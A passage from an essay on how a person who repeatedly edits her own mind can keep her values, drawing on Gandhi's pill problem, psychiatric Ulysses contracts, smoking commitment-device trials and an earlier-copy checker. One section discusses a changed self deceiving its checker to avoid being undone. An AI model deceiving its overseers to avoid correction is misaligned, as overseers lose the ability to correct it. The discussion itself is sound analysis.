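Counting edits doesn't tell her where to draw the line either, since a single badly chosen edit may be one too many. She can do better if she knows how her judgement is likely to fail. *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* recommends that people who know their judgement is warped in some way make a rule against the behaviour it leads to. For example, they should not cheat to seize power, even when doing so seems good for the tribe. The careful self-modifier could resolve never to edit her feelings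 about her brother, even when an edit seems to be in his interest. This protects her against a temptation she can predict, but not against an edit to her memory that unexpectedly makes her colder.

Any fence also stops good changes. Armstrong's reader nigerweiss worried that if people could veto any revision whose eventual results they disliked, a committed racist would stay racist forever. The reader suggested a cap of two or three revisions, which leaves some room for growth, and changing the cap later if the improved self agreed. But changing the cap brings back Gandhi's problem, because the person who raises it no longer has the same values as the person who set it.

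### One decision about the whole series

The alternative to drawing a line is for Gandhi to consider where the whole series of pills leads before he takes the first. He can predict that 95-per-cent Gandhi will accept the same bargain he did, and that 90-per-cent Gandhi will accept it again. His choice is therefore between staying at 100 per cent and eventually rampaging through Delhi, so he should refuse the first pill. People apply the same idea when they warn an alcoholic that one drink will lead to more.

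This is correct for a reasoner who can predict its later choices, and the realistic agent that Everitt and colleagues describe reasons this way. In the story of the pills, Gandhi takes the first pill because he does not reason this way.

However, this reasoning can make a person refuse too much. Alexander thinks it would be odd for Gandhi to turn down what is practically a free million dollars for becoming someone who would probably act no differently. Taking one pill makes the next more tempting but doesn't force him to take it. Whether he should take the first depends on what he would really do at the sixth. If he swears to stop at five and would keep that oath, he is choosing a series of only five pills. The two remedies therefore work best together. Gandhi can judge the whole series to see whether he needs a fence, such as the oath, and the fence lets him choose a shorter series.

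The careful self-modifier can't predict a hundred future choices in detail. Armstrong could say that he would change course now that he knew where his path led, but he knew this only because he had invented the path. The self-modifier can still examine the policy she is following and ask what would happen if she followed it many times. Even a seemingly cautious policy, such as accepting any edit that is 99 per cent safe, would probably lead her to lose something she values over a hundred edits.

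She could use this to set a limit on her edits. If she will accept a 5 per cent risk to her values over her whole life, and each edit carries an independent 1 per cent risk, she can make five edits, since 0.99⁵ is about 0.951. If she wants to make a hundred, each must carry a risk of only about 0.05 per cent, which would be very hard to confirm. She also has to keep counting past edits towards the limit. After five that seem to have gone well, she may feel that she is starting afresh with another 5 per cent to risk, which puts her in the same position as Gandhi considering the sixth pill.

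## What checks from outside the person can add

A limit on the number of edits works only if the careful self-modifier keeps an honest count, and after five edits she may not want to. If her brother controlled access to the editor, he could keep the count for her. The stepwise argument excludes such help, but if she accepts help, she can find some support for each premise outside her mind.

### Matching checks to premises

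A written record made before a change mainly supports premise 4, that she can tell afterwards whether the change went as she foresaw. The record will stay the same even as her memory of her old attitudes shifts towards her present ones. Because she may reinterpret a general principle after the change, she should also record particular cases, such as "if he rang at three in the morning, I would drive to him". If she writes entries on several days and in different moods, she also tests premise 1, because where the entries disagree she has no settled value to protect.

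People who know her can also help with premise 4, since they sometimes see changes that the person misses, as some carers of Parkinson's patients did. They should rate her both before and after the edit, ideally without knowing its date, because a friend who expects her to become colder may think she has. In the drift model, such help raises k, the share of accumulated drift that she notices and undoes. With a steady push of 0.5 per change, raising k from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts her long-run distance from her original values from 5 to 2.5. This works only if her friends compare her with how she was at the start. A friend who has been abroad for three years may be a better judge of that than one who sees her every week, who may get used to each small change.

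A reversible trial supports premise 2 because she can observe what a change does instead of predicting it, but the trial has to last long enough for the effects to appear. Many of the Parkinson's patients who developed compulsive behaviour did so years after starting treatment, so after a month's trial they would have wrongly concluded that the drug was safe.

Making one small change at a time helps her interpret a trial. If she makes three edits in the same week and becomes colder, any one or combination of them could be responsible. But a hundred edits, each with a two-month trial, would take almost 17 years. The Gandhi example also shows that small steps alone don't address premise 5, since he took his pills one at a time.

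With four of the five checks, the changed woman still makes the final decision. She can read the record, listen to her friends, and conclude that her old self was sentimental. Only a binding arrangement can overrule her, so only that check helps if her reasoning has failed (premise 3) or she no longer wants to keep to a limit on the series (premise 5).

### Ulysses contracts

Psychiatry has practical experience of letting a person's earlier decisions overrule later ones. In a psychiatric advance directive, someone who is well sets out how she wants doctors to treat her in a future crisis. In a self-binding directive, often called a Ulysses contract, she also consents in advance to compulsory admission and treatment, and she cannot revoke it in the circumstances she wrote it for, as *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains.

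The Netherlands has had a law on self-binding directives since 2008. According to *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues, 2023), a patient writes the directive with the professional treating her, and an independent doctor confirms that she is competent to do so. The directive must state the circumstances that call for compulsory treatment, the treatment she wants, how long it may last and when it must stop. German law makes ordinary advance directives binding but doesn't let patients set their own conditions for compulsory treatment. England and Wales have no specific law on self-binding.

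Few Dutch patients have written a self-binding directive. In *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) attribute this partly to professionals not knowing about the directives and partly to a slow legal procedure. Getting authorisation to enforce one can take more than four weeks, which defeats much of the purpose of acting early. The researchers interviewed seven patients, 13 professionals and a policy expert, most of whom had direct experience of these directives. One patient valued hers because she never becomes dangerous enough for doctors to admit her under the ordinary rules. The policy expert had seen patients stay in treatment voluntarily just because the directive existed. But the researchers found the patients through their clinicians, so people with bad experiences may be missing.

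The best evidence on outcomes concerns ordinary advance directives, which don't bind the patient in the same way. *Advance directives in patients with schizophrenia* cites two meta-analyses in which advance statements reduced compulsory admissions by 25 and 23 per cent. *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission* (Tinland, Loubière and colleagues, 2022) reports a French trial with 394 patients. Peer workers, who had been psychiatric patients themselves, offered to help half of them write a directive. Over the next year, 27.0 per cent of this group had a compulsory admission, compared with 39.9 per cent of the others.

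Similar numbers of people went into hospital in the first group (70) and the second (79), but 17 of the 70 went in only voluntarily, while all 79 had at least one compulsory admission. This fits the policy expert's impression that a directive can persuade people without anyone having to enforce it. However, only 29 people in the first group used their directive in a crisis, so some of the benefit may have come from planning ahead or talking to the peer worker.

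### Which self has authority

Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, asked people with bipolar disorder whether a plan they made when well should stand even if they disagree with it during an episode. Of the 565 who gave clear reasons, 82 per cent were in favour. Most of these said that their thinking becomes distorted when they are ill, and one described becoming "a different person with different thoughts, feelings and reactions". The survey probably overstates support, since only about 6 per cent of a charity's mailing list completed it and the question began by saying that some people think self-binding is a good idea.

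Twelve per cent were against it, and two fifths of them said their thinking during an episode is valid. One said that mania made them happy and productive and helped them move forward in life in ways that hospital could not. Another wrote that even when mad they were still human and had a right to make bad decisions. These people don't accept that their views when well should count as the views of the whole person.

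Ethicists have also asked whether an earlier self can bind a later one if the two are different enough, which was Beck's objection to the Russian nobleman's deed. Scholten and colleagues found that patients and professionals seldom raised this worry. Most people in the survey by Gergel and colleagues seemed to assume that a directive would apply only once they had clearly lost the ability to decide about treatment, in which case it would not overrule a competent later self.

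The careful self-modifier can't rely on that assumption. After an edit she may be calm, articulate and competent by any test a doctor could give, but care about different things. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* addresses a case closer to hers, because it describes contracts that take effect while the patient is most likely still legally competent. Some legal rules would also work against her. According to *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making*, Swiss doctors may depart from an advance directive if they reasonably doubt that it reflects the patient's current wishes. If the contented drug taker had written a directive, a rule like that would let doctors override it, since her current wish is to stay as she is.

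Another difference is that someone with bipolar disorder usually recovers and can then say whether the doctors were right to overrule her. She may also have been through several episodes before writing the directive, so she knows what she is like during them. A self-modifier has never been the person her directive would bind, and unless someone reverses the edit, her old self never returns to judge the decision.

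### Whether commitment devices hold

Economists have tested precommitment, which they call a commitment device, on more ordinary problems. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) ran a trial with 2,000 smokers in the Philippines. A bank offered 781 smokers a contract under which they paid their own money into an account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. Those who passed got their money back, and the bank gave the money of those who didn't to charity. Another group received cards with unpleasant pictures of smoking's effects, and a third received only basic information.

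Only 83 people signed the contract, and 66 per cent of them failed the test. But in a surprise test at twelve months, with no money at stake, people who had been offered the contract were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the group given basic information. Roughly 9 to 15 per cent of that group passed. The ranges reflect different assumptions about people the bank couldn't test. The cards had no detectable effect, and few people were still using them a year later, so relying on a written reminder alone may be risky.

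It is less clear how much of the benefit came from the contract's binding force. In the largest wave of the trial, 24 per cent of signers who took the later test passed it, compared with 18 per cent of people who had turned the contract down and 14 per cent of people who never received the offer. Chance could explain much of this, but Giné and colleagues mention that the offer may itself have encouraged some people to quit. For most signers, a bank employee also came round every week to collect deposits, and his visits may have mattered as much as the money. (Karlan was president of a company that sells commitment contracts, and Zinman advised it.)

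The timing of a commitment may matter a great deal. In *Evaluation of Combined Financial Incentives and Deposit Contract Intervention for Smoking Cessation*, Anderson, Horn and colleagues (2021) paid American smokers to quit for two months. They asked 59 people at the start whether they would put their future earnings at risk to stay off cigarettes for longer, and 26 agreed. In another group, six people got the same offer after they had already earned the money, and none took it. Six people is a very small sample, and the trial found no clear effect on quitting, but the result suggests that someone who plans to change her own mind should bind herself before the change, while the benefits of keeping it are still hypothetical.

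She might also choose the wrong terms. In an experiment reported in *When Commitment Fails* (John, 2018), savers set their own penalties for missing payments, and 55 per cent defaulted and lost money, possibly because they had made the penalties too small. Signing up isn't good evidence that people know their own weaknesses. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues found that about half of the people who signed contracts to go to the gym more often also signed contracts to go less often.

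All these devices were used on an easier problem than the self-modifier's. A smoker who breaks his contract usually still wishes he could quit, so the penalty only has to support that wish against his desire to smoke. If an edit removes the self-modifier's love for her brother, she has no such wish left for the penalty to support. The penalty has to take away something she still cares about, such as money, and she has to guess in advance that the edit won't change how much she cares about it.

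### An earlier copy with the power to undo

The commenter on *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* who favoured changing small parts one at a time also imagines a stronger arrangement. Before each modification, a person leaves behind a previous version of herself, which examines the changed version and can undo the change.

A copy of the person from before the change would solve several problems. It still has the old values, so it doesn't have to remember them. It can also react to things that nobody thought to write down. If the changed woman takes a quicker road to the shop and feels nothing, the copy may be dismayed and discover that she was fond of the old road. And one can ask the copy whether it approves of the change, rather than guess whether the earlier self would have.

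Suppose a person wants to be less angry, but the only edit available reduces every kind of anger equally. She wants to keep the anger that makes her object to wrongs, so she had reason to refuse the edit when she was on her own, but with outside checks she can try it.

1. For two months beforehand, she records every time she loses her temper. It happens 18 times, mostly over traffic, parking and her brother's lateness. Her employer also humiliates a colleague four times, and she objects on three of those occasions.
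2. She writes that she wants the outbursts to become rarer and the objections to continue, and that she would count silence as a loss even if it came to seem sensible to her.
3. Her brother and two colleagues separately rate how patient, warm and outspoken she is.
4. She makes a copy of herself and agrees with it that the edit will lapse after two months unless the copy renews it. She makes no other edits in that time.

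During the trial she loses her temper four times, and her brother says she is much better company. Her employer humiliates people on three more occasions, and both colleagues report that she said nothing. If she were still objecting three times in four, the chance of three silences in a row would be about 1 in 64, though that rate is based on only four occasions, so the real odds are less certain. She feels fine about staying silent because, she says, objecting never changed him and only made meetings longer.

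The copy now has to decide whether she has learned something or stopped caring. If a colleague had asked her to stay out of it, or if she had found that a written complaint worked better, the copy could accept her silence as the same value applied to new facts. But she has no such evidence, and she hasn't tried anything else to help her colleagues. The copy wanted to be calmer too, and it can see how much her brother has gained, but it still thinks someone ought to speak up, so it lets the edit lapse. They might try again with a weaker version, or look for one that affects only her temper in traffic.

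Today, a friend could do a cruder version of the same thing with the written record and a drug that wears off, but would have to work out from the record how she used to feel.

### Doubts about the checker

A copy has the same blind spots as the original. If she has always underrated how much her anger protects her colleagues, so has the copy, and if she wanted the edit badly enough to misread the evidence for it, the copy may misread the results. Other people have different blind spots, but they also have their own interests, and her employer, for example, would welcome the edit. Scholten and colleagues report a similar fear among patients and professionals that relatives or clinicians might pressure a patient who is writing a directive, and they suggest involving a trusted or neutral person. It would be sensible for her to check the edit with both a copy and several people who don't all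 gain from the same outcome.

The checker could also block real growth, as an earlier copy of the man who tolerated slavery would have done. Anyone who finds that intolerable has a reason to want something other than value preservation. In a milder design, the copy could hear the arguments that changed his mind before it decides, which would give him a chance to convince it. The commenter also suggests that a very old version might only advise an intermediate one, which keeps the power to undo changes, or that the versions might vote. Both would allow more growth, but also more drift.

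A changed self may deceive the checker, and she may have a strong motive to, since the commenter notes that undoing a change might just mean terminating the version that has it. The suggested remedy is to stay honest with the evaluator about what one is like, but an edit could weaken honesty as easily as it weakens anger. The anger trial is less vulnerable to deception because the copy relied on what colleagues saw and the edit lapsed by default, so she gained nothing by avoiding the copy's questions. Small changes also help, because a woman who is slightly cleverer than her copy will find it harder to fool the copy than one who is a hundred edits ahead.

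After enough edits, though, someone has to either trust the checker with decisions it no longer understands or replace it. The commenter thinks some version of the person must be able to rewrite the whole arrangement, because otherwise it will become a "stupid broken formality". Patients face a smaller version of this problem when their directives go out of date. But replacing the checker changes the standard. In the drift model, with k at 0.1 and a steady push of 0.5, a woman who replaces her checker with her current self after every ten changes drifts about 3.3 units in each round. After 100 changes she is about 33 units away on average, compared with 5 if she keeps her original self as the checker. She could slow the drift by letting the oldest copy approve each replacement for as long as it can follow the reasons.

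### Promises

The same commenter thinks that when a mind changes enormously and still treats people well, it may often be because it is keeping a promise. As a mind grows, general kindness may turn into a kind of utilitarianism that would rather use the resources that keep existing people alive for something it values more, or into concern for all the new people it could create. Armstrong's later versions widened their concern in a similar way. A promise to particular people is harder to widen, so the commenter would look for someone who has kept promises when doing so was against her own interests and she expected no reward.

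The essay's author accepted part of this but thought that a mind whose kindness had grown would probably not kill people for their atoms, since killing them isn't kind, while a mind that wanted only to maximise pleasure would. This answer assumes that the mind still means by "kindness" roughly what people mean now, and the commenter worried that it might not.

A promise also gives someone else a claim on the person who makes it. If the careful self-modifier promises her brother that she will phone every Sunday and never lie to him, he will know when she misses a call, and she can't simply release herself from the promise. But an edit could weaken her respect for promises along with her other values. The commenter compares her to couples who stay together while both partners change a great deal, but points out that her position is harder because she would be growing alone and would have to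 stay committed to people who could no longer keep up with her.

Even if she keeps her promise, it may protect her brother better than it protects her love for him. She might phone him every Sunday for thirty years because she said she would, and feel nothing when he answers. He would still have a sister who calls and tells him the truth, but she would have refused the edit if she had known that only this would be left.
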